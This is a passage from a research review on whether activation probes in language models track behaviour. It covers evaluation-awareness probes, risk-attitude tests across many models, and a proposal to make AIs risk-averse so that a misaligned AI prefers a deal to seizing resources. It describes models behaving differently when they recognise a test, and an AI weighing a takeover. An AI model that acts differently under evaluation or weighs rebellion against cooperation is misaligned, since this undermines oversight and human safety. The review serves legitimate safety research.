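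Formatting and the way the measure is defined also affect comparisons between models. GPT-OSS-20B had a much higher peak with its default chat template, the standard formatting around a conversation, than with two alternatives. The network was the same each time, so the formatting accounts for part of the score. And because the measure is a distance from 0.5, an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, although at 0.3 the probe ranks the prompts backwards. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a reversal of this kind in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. When they averaged its probe scores over all tokens, the same side of the scale indicated a test on two benchmarks and ordinary use on a third.

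### Eleven models in three families

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested the power law on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Like Chaudhary and colleagues, Manek built the probes from 203 synthetic pairs of prompts. One question in the earlier study is whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, with the answers (A) Yes and (B) No. Manek appended either the answer that fits an evaluation or the one that fits deployment (ordinary use), and recorded the activation at the answer letter. Manek then took the difference between the two mean activations to get one direction for each layer.

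The test set was 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from evaluation contexts and half from deployment. Manek scored each prompt by projecting every token's activation onto the direction and averaging the results, then used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two groups. The AUROC shows only that the groups differ. Manek warns against reading a higher score as "more evaluation-like" because the direction came from answer letters, while the scores came from whole prompts.

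Manek reports the layer with the highest AUROC for each model. Manek used the same 400 prompts to choose that layer and to calculate its AUROC, so the reported values are somewhat too high. Models with more layers also have more chances for one layer to score high by luck.

The behavioural test used the same prompts. Each model had to classify each prompt, in one word, as more likely to come from an evaluation or from deployment. Accuracy is the share of valid answers that were correct.

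| Model | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
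| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

Neither of the larger families follows a power law. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rises up to the 3B model, falls to its lowest value at 7B and then partly recovers. In Gemma 2, it falls steadily with size. Two checks make contamination a less likely explanation. Manek gave the models the first 60% of some test questions, and their completions had little in common with the real endings. All 11 models also predicted the test questions less well than similar questions from the same dataset. Neither check rules out a more general familiarity with writing about AI evaluations.

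The best layer changes with size too. It is near the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models and near the beginning in the 14B and 32B models. Gemma 2 shows a similar shift between 9B and 27B, while in both Llama models the best layer is in the middle. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may represent testing as an abstract property of the whole prompt, which is available in early layers.

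The 14B model's best score, an AUROC of 0.754, may reflect the vocabulary of the prompts more than any concept of being tested. The model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 means layer 1, and Manek read activations before each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens. If the layer numbering is as described, the score comes from token vectors that the model has not yet combined, and averaging those amounts to a weighted word count. The direction would be equally crude, because at that point the activation at an answer letter depends only on which letter it is.

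Manek concludes that AUROC alone does not predict behaviour, but does not report a correlation coefficient across models. Applying the standard formula to the rows above gives a correlation between peak AUROC and accuracy of −0.09 across all 11 models, −0.73 across the six Qwen 2.5 models, and almost exactly +1.0 across the three Gemma 2 models.

These samples are very small. Even if the 11 models were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation would extend from about −0.65 to 0.54, so the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. The interval for Qwen extends from −0.97 to 0.21. The three Gemma models would fall in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six. The overall correlation also includes Llama 3.2 1B, which had the highest AUROC of all but gave a valid answer to only 60% of the prompts. Leaving it out changes the correlation from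 −0.09 to +0.07.

The opposite signs in the two families could reflect a failure of measurement invariance, though nine models are too few to establish one. The depth of the best layer also correlates with accuracy in opposite directions, at −0.90 in Qwen and +0.72 in Gemma by the same calculation.

Part of the difficulty is in the behavioural measure. With 400 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, and five of the 11 models are within about one standard error of chance, which leaves a probe little to predict. These models may still be able to recognise tests, since a model that always answers "evaluation" would also be right on half of the prompts. An overall leaning towards one answer affects accuracy but not AUROC.

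### Why AUROC is not a level of awareness

Because AUROC depends only on the order of scores within one model, a model that nearly always shows evaluation awareness can have the same AUROC as one that rarely does.

A probe's AUROC can also be high for reasons unrelated to testing. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from users' requests. When a language model rewrote the requests in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format rather than academic tone.

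Training a new probe on both layouts in both contexts reduced the error to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this as evidence that the probe can learn the context itself. But the conversational "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which Devbunova describes as an approximation. An opening line may contain no sign of a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise the dataset's style instead. In a comparison between models, a higher AUROC could therefore mean a clearer representation of layout or writing style.

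The labels in these tests also record where a prompt came from, not whether the model recognised it as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) tried to obtain a better label by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. With a system prompt that encouraged this, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on the knowledge test MMLU, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 14.8% on a collection of real users' conversations. A probe that perfectly separated benchmarks from conversations would therefore fail to match the symbol on most HarmBench prompts.

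Donnelly and colleagues then built ten linear probes on the original model and applied them to the trained model before the symbol appeared. None reliably predicted the symbol. Because the training may have changed how the model represents evaluations, this result is weaker evidence against probes fitted and used on the same model.

Heidari and colleagues fitted and used each probe on the same model. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer separated evaluations from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. They also had GPT-5.4 grade, from 0 to 3, how clearly each model's outputs showed awareness of being tested. Across 1,000 prompts per model, the rank correlation between probe score and grade never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was below that of random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs were graded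 0, which left little variation to predict. Steering towards the evaluation side nevertheless raised the average grade in three models, with maximum increases of about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

The choice of behavioural measure can change how the models rank. Under these grading instructions, 5.4% of outputs from Qwen3-8B and 3.2% from Olmo3-7B Think had a grade above 0. Under a second set of instructions, which used a scale from 0 to 100 and defined only its ends, the shares were 3.1% and 57.6%. Heidari and colleagues read 80 of the outputs rated highly only under the second set and found an explicit reference to evaluation in four. Most of the others discussed the role or instructions the model had received.

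Asking models whether they were being tested can also rank them in the opposite order from counting how often they mention it unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned them spontaneously less often, at 2.3% compared with 11.0%. A probe could not agree with both rankings, so testers have to specify which behaviour it should predict before they check whether it does.

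### One model's activations and six models' behaviour

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) appears to compare a probe with behaviour across open and closed models. The researchers started with 371 role-play scenarios that tempt a model to lie, such as an employee explaining a missed deadline to a manager. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each scenario seven times to make it sound like an ordinary user's request. An evaluation-awareness probe scored the versions, and the researchers kept the one it scored as most like deployment. Six models then answered the original and rewritten prompts, and other models judged whether each answer was honest, deceptive or a refusal.

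The share of deceptive answers fell by 39 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29 in Claude Opus 4.1 and 23 in both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The fall of 3 points in GPT-OSS-20B was not statistically significant. (The paper's abstract gives Claude the largest reduction, but its own results give that place to Llama.)

The researchers had no access to the internals of GPT-4.1, Claude or Gemini, so all the probe scores came from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt therefore has the same score whichever model answers it, and the score can't explain why Gemini changed more than GPT-4.1. The study's "awareness elasticity" has the same limitation. To calculate it, the researchers added points for each answer that moved from deceptive to honest or to a refusal, subtracted points for moves towards deception, and divided the average by 0.3 for every model. The 0.3 is the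 average relative rise in the Llama probe's score, so all the differences in elasticity between models come from behaviour.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing prompts with a Llama probe may give Llama a "home field advantage". They also report that prompts that raised the probe score more led to less deceptive answers more often, especially in the larger models. This is evidence that a score from one model can help predict which prompts will change another model's behaviour.

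It is less clear that evaluation awareness caused the changes. In the original deadline scenario, Claude spoke as the employee and gave the manager a false excuse. In the rewritten version, a user described the missed deadline and asked what to say, and Claude advised honesty. A model might be more honest when giving advice than when playing a role, even if it never considered whether it was being tested. The rewriting also only partly succeeded by the probe's own standard, since the share of prompts above its threshold for deployment rose from 14.8% to just 26.4%.

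### Questionnaires answered on behalf of 272 people

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) found a clearer link between internal measures and behaviour. It used data from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires on matters such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction, with 114 items measuring 16 traits in total. For each student and each questionnaire, the researchers put the student's answers to it in a prompt and asked a model to answer the other six as that student would.

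The 14 models came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, in seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each size had a base variant, trained only to continue text, and an instruct variant, also trained to follow instructions.

The behavioural measure is how strongly a model links one trait with another. The 16 traits form 120 pairs, and Hsu and colleagues calculated the correlation for each pair from each model's answers. They then fitted a line that predicts the model's correlations from the students'. A slope of 1 means that the correlations vary as much in the model's answers as among the students. With a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of zero, a correlation of 0.4 among the students would predict one of 0.6 in the model's answers. Small models had slopes below 1, and most of the larger ones had slopes above 1.

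Measurement error weakens the correlations between traits in human data, so a model that had learned the true relationships would seem to exaggerate them. Correcting for this error using the seven whole questionnaires still leaves slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. The same correction applied to all 16 traits gives slopes of 0.62 to 0.92, but several of those traits have only two items each and poor reliability estimates. It is therefore uncertain whether the larger models exaggerate the true relationships, although they clearly link traits more strongly than the smaller models do.

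For the internal measure, the researchers computed a direction for each trait. They wrote prompts describing people who gave the highest possible answers on that trait's items, and others who gave the lowest, and randomised all other answers. Given each prompt, the model answered open questions on topics such as weekends and friendships. The trait's direction is the difference in mean activation between the high and low conditions. The researchers compared each pair of directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The geometry score is the correlation between these 120 similarities and the 120 human correlations.

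Qwen 14B Instruct had a geometry score of 0.66, Qwen 7B Instruct 0.42 and Llama 8B Instruct 0.37. None of the base variants exceeded 0.14. Across all 14 variants, the geometry score correlated with the behavioural slope at r = 0.68 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.87, p = 0.008). Removing any one variant left the correlation between 0.58 and 0.74. Controlling for log model size gave a partial correlation of 0.69, and controlling for instruction tuning as well reduced it to 0.55.

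The link comes mainly from the instruct variants, where the correlation is 0.90, compared with 0.17 among the base variants. There are only seven of each, and the difference between the two correlations is not quite significant (p = 0.064). The base variants' geometry scores are all low, which leaves little variation to correlate with behaviour. Qwen 14B Base had a geometry score of just 0.13 but a behavioural slope of 1.28, so a low geometry score does not always mean weak links between traits.

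The traits in this study, as in some other probe studies, belong to the people described in the prompts. The models differ in how strongly they infer one human trait from another, which is not a difference in a disposition such as risk-seeking.

### Slopes from probes and slopes from answers

Hsu and colleagues also used ridge probes to read the traits in nine of the variants, seven instruct and two base. They trained the probes to predict the student's real answer to an item from the model's activation just before it answered. They then used the probes' predictions to calculate correlations between traits and compared these with the human correlations, as they had for the models' own answers.

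The slopes from the probes were between 1.38 and 1.77, while those from the models' answers were between 0.52 and 1.53. The gap was widest in the small models. Qwen 0.5B Instruct had a probe slope of 1.47 and a behavioural slope of 0.52, compared with 1.77 and 1.53 for Qwen 14B Instruct. Hsu and colleagues call the gap "readout attenuation". The method itself can produce such a gap, so the gap doesn't establish what the name could suggest, that small models have strong links between traits internally but fail to express them.

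A probe trained on noisy data exaggerates correlations. Suppose two traits have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, and the activations contain a reading of each trait with independent error of variance 1. The best linear prediction of each trait uses both readings:

prediction of trait 1 = 0.47 × reading 1 + 0.13 × reading 2

prediction of trait 2 = 0.13 × reading 1 + 0.47 × reading 2

Each prediction also uses the other trait's reading, because the traits are related. The predictions therefore correlate at 0.69, although the traits correlate at 0.5. If the error variance were only 0.1, the predictions would correlate at 0.54.

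Hsu and colleagues tested how noise affects the slope, using artificial activations generated from the human correlations. An accurate method would recover a slope of 1 from these activations. The recovered slope was between 1.03 and 1.11 when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, and between 1.39 and 1.56 when the signal was a tenth as strong as the noise. Noise alone can therefore explain much of the probe results from the real models.

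The researchers estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it. The adjusted slopes ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 and correlated with the behavioural slopes at r = 0.88 across the nine models, compared with 0.91 before the adjustment. The researchers describe the adjusted values as approximate because their noise estimate came from a different analysis, of the reliability of the trait directions.

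Model size predicts behaviour nearly as well as the probe does. Across the same nine models, the logarithm of size correlates with the behavioural slope at 0.89. The paper does not report this figure, which was calculated from its published slopes and nominal parameter counts. Controlling for size reduces the correlation between the unadjusted probe slopes and the behavioural slopes from 0.91 to 0.71. The probe may still add information, but a tester could get most of the prediction from the nominal parameter count alone.

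The probe also largely misses the effect of instruction tuning. The slope from Llama 8B's answers is 1.00 in the base variant and 1.35 in the instruct variant, while the probe slope rises only from 1.63 to 1.70. One possible reason is that the probe does some of the psychological inference itself. The prompt includes the student's answers to one questionnaire, and the activations may just encode those answers. A probe trained on real students' answers can then learn which responses usually accompany loneliness, whether or not the model has made that connection. When the researchers shuffled the activations between students in Llama 8B Instruct, the slope fell from 1.70 to 0.25, so the activations do contain information about individual students, but the model may not have inferred it. Fitting the same regression directly to the answers in the prompt would show how much the activations add.

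The steering results are also weak evidence that models use these directions. In one run on Llama 8B Instruct, the effects of steering each trait on the others resembled the human correlations (r = 0.28, p = 0.009). A separate run with the directions from the geometry analysis gave r = 0.14, which was not significant.

### Why the link appears in only one case

The internal and behavioural measures are much more alike in Hsu and colleagues' questionnaire study than in Manek's study of evaluation awareness. Hsu and colleagues compare both measures with the same human correlations among the same 16 traits, so a model that has learned human psychology well would tend to do well on both. Manek's internal measure is how clearly two groups of prompts separate at whichever layer separates them best, while the behavioural measure is how well the model can name the right group in one word. A model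 could clearly represent a difference in vocabulary between the groups without having learned that the difference is related to testing.

Behaviour also varies more in the questionnaire study, where the largest behavioural slope is about three times the smallest. In Manek's data, 10 of the 11 accuracies are between 0.475 and 0.615, and the exception, Gemma 2 2B, strongly influences any correlation.

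The choice of layer may also matter. Manek's best layers range from the first to nearly the last, so scores from different models may reflect different stages of processing. Hsu and colleagues chose among layers from the middle onwards. Using the sampled layer nearest to 60% depth in every model changed the geometry score by only 0.035 on average, although it lowered Qwen 14B Instruct's score from 0.66 to 0.51.

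Finally, the 14 variants differ in size and instruction tuning, which are likely to affect both measures. Larger models and instruction-tuned models tend to have higher geometry scores and steeper behavioural slopes. The partial correlation of 0.55 suggests that these two factors don't fully explain the link between the measures, but 14 related variants from two families are too few to be sure. In Manek's data, size has no consistent relation to either measure. The two studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

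If the correlation of 0.68 held in a population of 200 models, a tester could compute geometry scores for all 200 and run behavioural tests on 20 chosen at random. The resulting estimate of how strongly the average model links human traits with one another would be about as precise as one from behavioural tests alone on 34 models. At the ends of the correlation's 95% interval, the equivalent number would be 21 or 63. Estimating how often models take risks in this way would require a similar correlation for choices that the models make as themselves.

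## Risk attitudes measured by behaviour across many models

Researchers have measured how much risk models take in their own choices, in samples of up to 50 models. A probe for risk attitudes would have to predict these results, so it matters whether they reflect one stable trait or several unrelated habits.

### Why the distribution matters

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Suppose an AI has goals its developers did not intend, and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all the universe's resources. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe's resources for it to prefer cooperating. A risk-averse AI would cooperate in exchange for much less.

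The paper illustrates this with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α is its degree of risk aversion. Utility can never exceed 1, so when α is 0.01 even unlimited wealth is barely better than a few hundred dollars. Suppose that rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that the AI thinks people are 51% likely to pay a promised sum x. It then prefers to cooperate if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.50, which is true once x reaches about $394. With α = 0.000001, the necessary offer is $3.94 million. Forethought recommends that AI companies start by measuring how risk-averse their models already are.

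The extremes of the distribution matter more here than the average, because an offer that satisfies a typical model would not satisfy a nearly risk-neutral one. An extremely risk-averse AI is also a problem, because it might take a near-certain chance to steal $10 instead of waiting for a larger payment that might not come.

Critics object that risk-neutral AIs may be safer in one respect, because they might rebel early, when they would probably fail. Critics argue that a failed rebellion would do more to convince people of the danger than a deal in which an AI admits to having bad goals. Defenders reply that this accepts a real chance that the rebellion succeeds. Critics also suspect that a very cautious AI would avoid deals as well as rebellion, or would take control because it saw people as a risk to its wealth.

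Another objection is that a model trained to be cautious with small gambles may not be cautious when it has a chance to take over. Defenders of the proposal report that, in small experiments on models with about 8 billion parameters, caution carried over from low to high stakes well but far from perfectly. A survey based on everyday gambles would therefore provide only part of the information the proposal needs.

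### How to measure a risk attitude

Economists usually infer risk attitudes from choices with known odds. In a lottery choice, a person picks one of several gambles that differ in risk and average payoff. An investment task measures the share of a sum that a person puts into a risky asset. A third method measures a gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payment that a person considers equally good.

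For an AI with the utility function above and α = 0.01, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 0.316. The certainty equivalent c solves 1 − e^(−0.01c) = 0.316, so it is about $38. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so the AI would give up about $12 to avoid the risk. It would choose a sure $40 over the gamble, but not a sure $35.

An AI with α = 0.000001 would value the same gamble at $50 to the nearest cent, so it would look risk-neutral on this test. Yet it would value a 50% chance of $10 million at only about $693,000. Testers therefore have to use stakes of the size they care about.

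### Fifty models and five tests

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) made the largest comparison in *AI as Decision-Maker*, giving 50 models five tests and repeating each test 100 times per model. In one test, the model said whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. The other four tests produce a number, and models differed widely on all four.

| Test | What the model does | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
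|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 | 0.00 | 8.11 |
| Gneezy-Potters | Invests part of $10 in an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake | $0.00 | $9.56 |
| Eckel-Grossman | Picks one of six gambles, scored from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Real investment | Chooses, from 0 to 10, how much to put in a stock fund instead of Treasury bonds | 1.93 | 9.00 |

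Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". Their main evidence comes from multiplying the stakes by 10 and by 100 and ranking the models again. In the real investment test, the original ranking explained 73% of the variance in the ranking at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times. In the other two tests with stakes, it explained between 45% and 64%.

This shows that models keep roughly the same order when one number in a prompt changes, but not that they have the kind of risk aversion Forethought has in mind. In the Gneezy-Potters test, an AI with that kind of risk aversion and α = 0.01 would invest $5.95 whether it had $10, $100 or $1,000, because its attitude to losing a dollar does not depend on its wealth. Mistral-7B invested an average of $5.65 out of $10, which is close, but it invested $58.75 out of $100 and $587 out of $1,000. The value of α that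 would explain its choices falls from about 0.01 at the lowest stakes to 0.0001 at the highest. Mistral-7B seems to choose a percentage and largely ignore the amount at stake.

Some answers may also reflect how well a model understood the question. If the winner of a Gneezy-Potters bet keeps the stake and gains 2.5 times as much, each dollar invested earns 15.5 cents on average. If the prize includes the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and a model that invests nothing is just calculating the return correctly. Yi-6B must sometimes have invested more money than it had, because its answers had an average of 7.48 and a standard deviation of 6.46, which is impossible if all the answers are between 0 and 10.

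### Do the tests measure one trait?

If a single trait drives all four numbers, a model that takes more risk in one test should tend to take more in the others. The published averages make it possible to calculate the correlations across the 50 models:

| | Questionnaire | Gneezy-Potters | Eckel-Grossman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gneezy-Potters | 0.08 | | |
| Eckel-Grossman | 0.04 | −0.06 | |
| Real investment | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

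Only the correlation of 0.31 is statistically distinguishable from zero, and even that result assumes the 50 models are independent, although 11 of them are versions of Llama. A probe that perfectly predicted how much models invest in the Gneezy-Potters test would barely help predict which Eckel-Grossman gamble they pick.

The models really do differ, but in different ways from test to test. Random variation in the answers doesn't explain this. Each average comes from 100 answers, so random variation accounts for only about 1% of the differences between models in the Gneezy-Potters test. Standardising the four scores and averaging them would measure whatever the tests share with a reliability of about 0.38.

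The data may also contain mistakes. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B have identical averages and standard deviations on three of the four tests, which suggests a copying error. One such error could not explain six low correlations.

Ouyang and colleagues instead checked whether the risk type a model claimed to be predicted its results on the other four tests, controlling for model size, sampling temperature and base model. The statistically significant differences were in the expected direction, but in three of the four tests, only one of the two comparisons with risk-neutral answers was significant. This pattern is compatible with a weak common trait, but it is not strong evidence that a model's risk attitude carries over from one task to another.

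Research on people gives some support to both views. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological work that treats risk attitude as a lasting trait across many areas of life. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) cites economic studies in which people's risk preferences are not consistent across domains. Both can be true if people have a general tendency and also large differences specific to each domain. For models, the correlations above are consistent with a general tendency, but only a small one.

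### A risk-aversion parameter for 12 models

Buchanan and Foster studied a single domain, with more precise measurements. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios at a time, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with one letter. For the seven open-weight models, they read the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For the five closed models, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

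They then fitted a formula for the value of a portfolio:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's risk aversion. If β is zero, only the expected return matters. All 12 estimates of β were positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, which is nearly four times as high. Estimates also differed between models from the same developer, with 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini.

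These differences in β are large enough to change decisions. Suppose a risky portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. With Qwen3-8B's β, the risky portfolio is worth 10 − 0.0031 × 1,000 = 6.9 and the safer one 5 − 0.0031 × 125 = 4.6. With Ministral's β, the values are −1.4 and 3.6, so the safer portfolio is preferred.

A second parameter, κ, measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. The logit gap between two options is κ times the difference in V, so a model with a low κ chooses almost at random even when it has a clear preference. Estimates of κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B.

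This complicates the use of the share of gambles a model accepts as the criterion for a risk probe, though it is the obvious choice. For the pair of portfolios above, the fitted formula predicts that Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B would each take the risky one about 38% of the time. But Ministral has a higher β than Gemma (0.0114 versus 0.008), so it dislikes risk more, and a lower κ (0.098 versus 0.249), so it acts on its preferences less consistently. A probe validated only against the share of risky choices could be measuring either parameter.

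Buchanan and Foster ran six tests of whether the choices were coherent enough to count as preferences. Every model consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Preferences were rarely circular, although Claude 4.5 Haiku passed only 86% of the circularity tests. The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical. They should have chosen each letter half of the time, but several almost always chose the same letter. Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two over the other.

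The researchers controlled for the preference for a letter by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Anyone validating a probe would need to do the same, because otherwise a tendency to answer "A" could look like a preference for whichever portfolio came first. Their results apply only to immediate answers, since the models had no chance to reason before choosing.

### Risk bias and risk sensitivity

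A model may choose a risky action because it is risk-seeking or because it underestimates the danger. Sun and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in six models and 100 people. The three tasks were steering a drone past obstacles, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. In each task, the model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to aggressive.

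The researchers fitted a curve that gives a model's expected action (from 1 to 5) at each level of perceived risk (from 0 to 1). The steepness of the curve is the model's risk sensitivity. The area under it is the model's risk bias, which is higher for bolder models. A model whose expected action falls in a straight line from 5 to 1 as perceived risk rises has a bias of 3. A model that always chooses action 3 has the same bias but no sensitivity.

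Most models gave consistent answers when they faced the same situation repeatedly. At a given level of perceived risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common action 99.7% of the time on average, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. The models' ranking by sensitivity changed across tasks. Five of the six models kept the same order by bias in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

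Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the three tasks' rankings after leaving out Grok 4 (Kendall's W = 1.00). With all six models, W falls to 0.62 (calculated from the ranks they describe) and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving out a model that doesn't fit the pattern after seeing the results is hard to justify, though Grok 4 was also the least consistent within tasks. The agreement among the other five is still unlikely to be luck. If the rankings were random, the chance that all three would match after dropping any one model is at most 1 in 2,400.

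A better reason for doubt is that all three tasks have the same format, a risk rating followed by a choice on a five-step scale. A model that tends to give high risk ratings, or to avoid the ends of a scale, would do so in every task and would keep its rank for that reason. The four tests in the 50-model study have different formats, and their results show little agreement. Campbell and Fiske's advice to measure a trait by several methods applies here. No study has yet shown that models keep the same risk ranking when the format changes.

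The six models also differed less in bias than the 100 people did. A narrow spread would make it harder to measure differences between models with a probe, but six models are too few to show how wide the spread would be among 200 models.

### How further training changes the results

Training after the initial stage can greatly change a model's results on these measures. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on sets of harmless, helpful or honest example answers, and on all three sets combined (178 examples), then repeated the tests.

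| Version of Mistral-7B | Questionnaire | Gneezy-Potters | Eckel-Grossman | Real investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three sets took less risk in every test, and the researchers conclude that ethical training makes models risk-averse. The results for the other versions are less clear. The helpful version chose safer gambles than the original but put more money into stocks and rated itself as more willing to take risks. Yet all four fine-tuned versions, including this one, called themselves risk-averse every time they were asked. If risk attitude were one trait, training should have moved each version's scores in the same direction across the tests.

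Some of the change may have nothing to do with risk. A score of 2.00 in the Eckel-Grossman test means the model chose option B all 100 times. The version trained on all three sets still chose B every time when instructed to be risk-loving, and it invested nothing in the Gneezy-Potters test under the same instruction. Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting risk aversion, but a model that had learned to answer "B" out of habit would get the same Eckel-Grossman score.

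They also fine-tuned four other models and estimated that a 10% improvement in ethics scores reduces risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Each model answered 500 times, but with only five models, there are only five different changes in ethics scores. Mistral-7B had one of the largest falls in risk-taking, while GPT-4o, which already had high ethics scores, hardly changed.

Buchanan and Foster used fine-tuning to set a model's risk attitude. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new portfolios. Both results are close to their targets but differ from them by more than three times the reported standard error. Such copies would be useful for testing a probe because their true risk aversion is known and they are otherwise similar. A probe that passed this test might still fail on models whose risk attitudes arose in ordinary training.

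### Self-reports as a cheap substitute

A questionnaire, like a probe, is a quick measure that might substitute for behavioural tests, so its results across many models are a useful precedent. Across the 50 models, the questionnaire score correlates with the three behavioural tests at only 0.08, 0.04 and 0.23. One model, Baichuan2-7B, rated itself 0 every time, and excluding it raises the correlations to 0.21, 0.08 and 0.32. Individual models can be inconsistent. Gemma 2 2B always called itself risk-averse but always rated its willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10, and it never invested anything in the Gneezy-Potters test.

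The preregistered study *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* has the closest existing design for validating a risk probe. It compared models' self-reports with their behaviour and found that the two diverge. A probe study could use the same design with a probe score in place of the questionnaire. The probe score would need to correlate with risk behaviour more strongly than the questionnaire does, because correlations as low as the questionnaire's would let researchers skip hardly any behavioural tests.

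## Risk-taking directions inside four models

A model that calls itself cautious may still take large gambles, and comparing its answers with its choices doesn't explain why. A questionnaire and a risk-taking task might put the model in different internal states, or the model may compute its answers about risk separately from its choices. Kocielnik and colleagues investigated this by making the same change to a model's activations during both tests. If one internal quantity controlled both the answers and the choices, raising it should make the model take more risks and describe itself as more willing to take them. They studied four open-weight chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B.

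### Two tasks and two questionnaires

In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. With three loss cards, a player who turns five cards has a 59% chance of avoiding all three, and a player who turns ten has a 31% chance. The number of loss cards and the sizes of the gains and losses vary from board to board. The models had to state in advance how many cards they would turn.

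In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money to a temporary bank, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and that money is lost. As in the card task, the models stated a number in advance, in this case the number of pumps. The two tasks pose a similar dilemma, but only the card task gives the odds.

The researchers did not sample answers. They read the probability that a model gave to each possible number and calculated the log-odds of a risky answer. For the card task, with k as the number of cards, this is

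log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16)

A value of zero means the model is equally likely to turn more than half of the cards or to stop at half. The models put about 98% of the probability on valid numbers in the card task, but only about 4% in the balloon task, because they rarely began their reply with a bare number. The balloon results therefore describe a kind of answer the models rarely gave.

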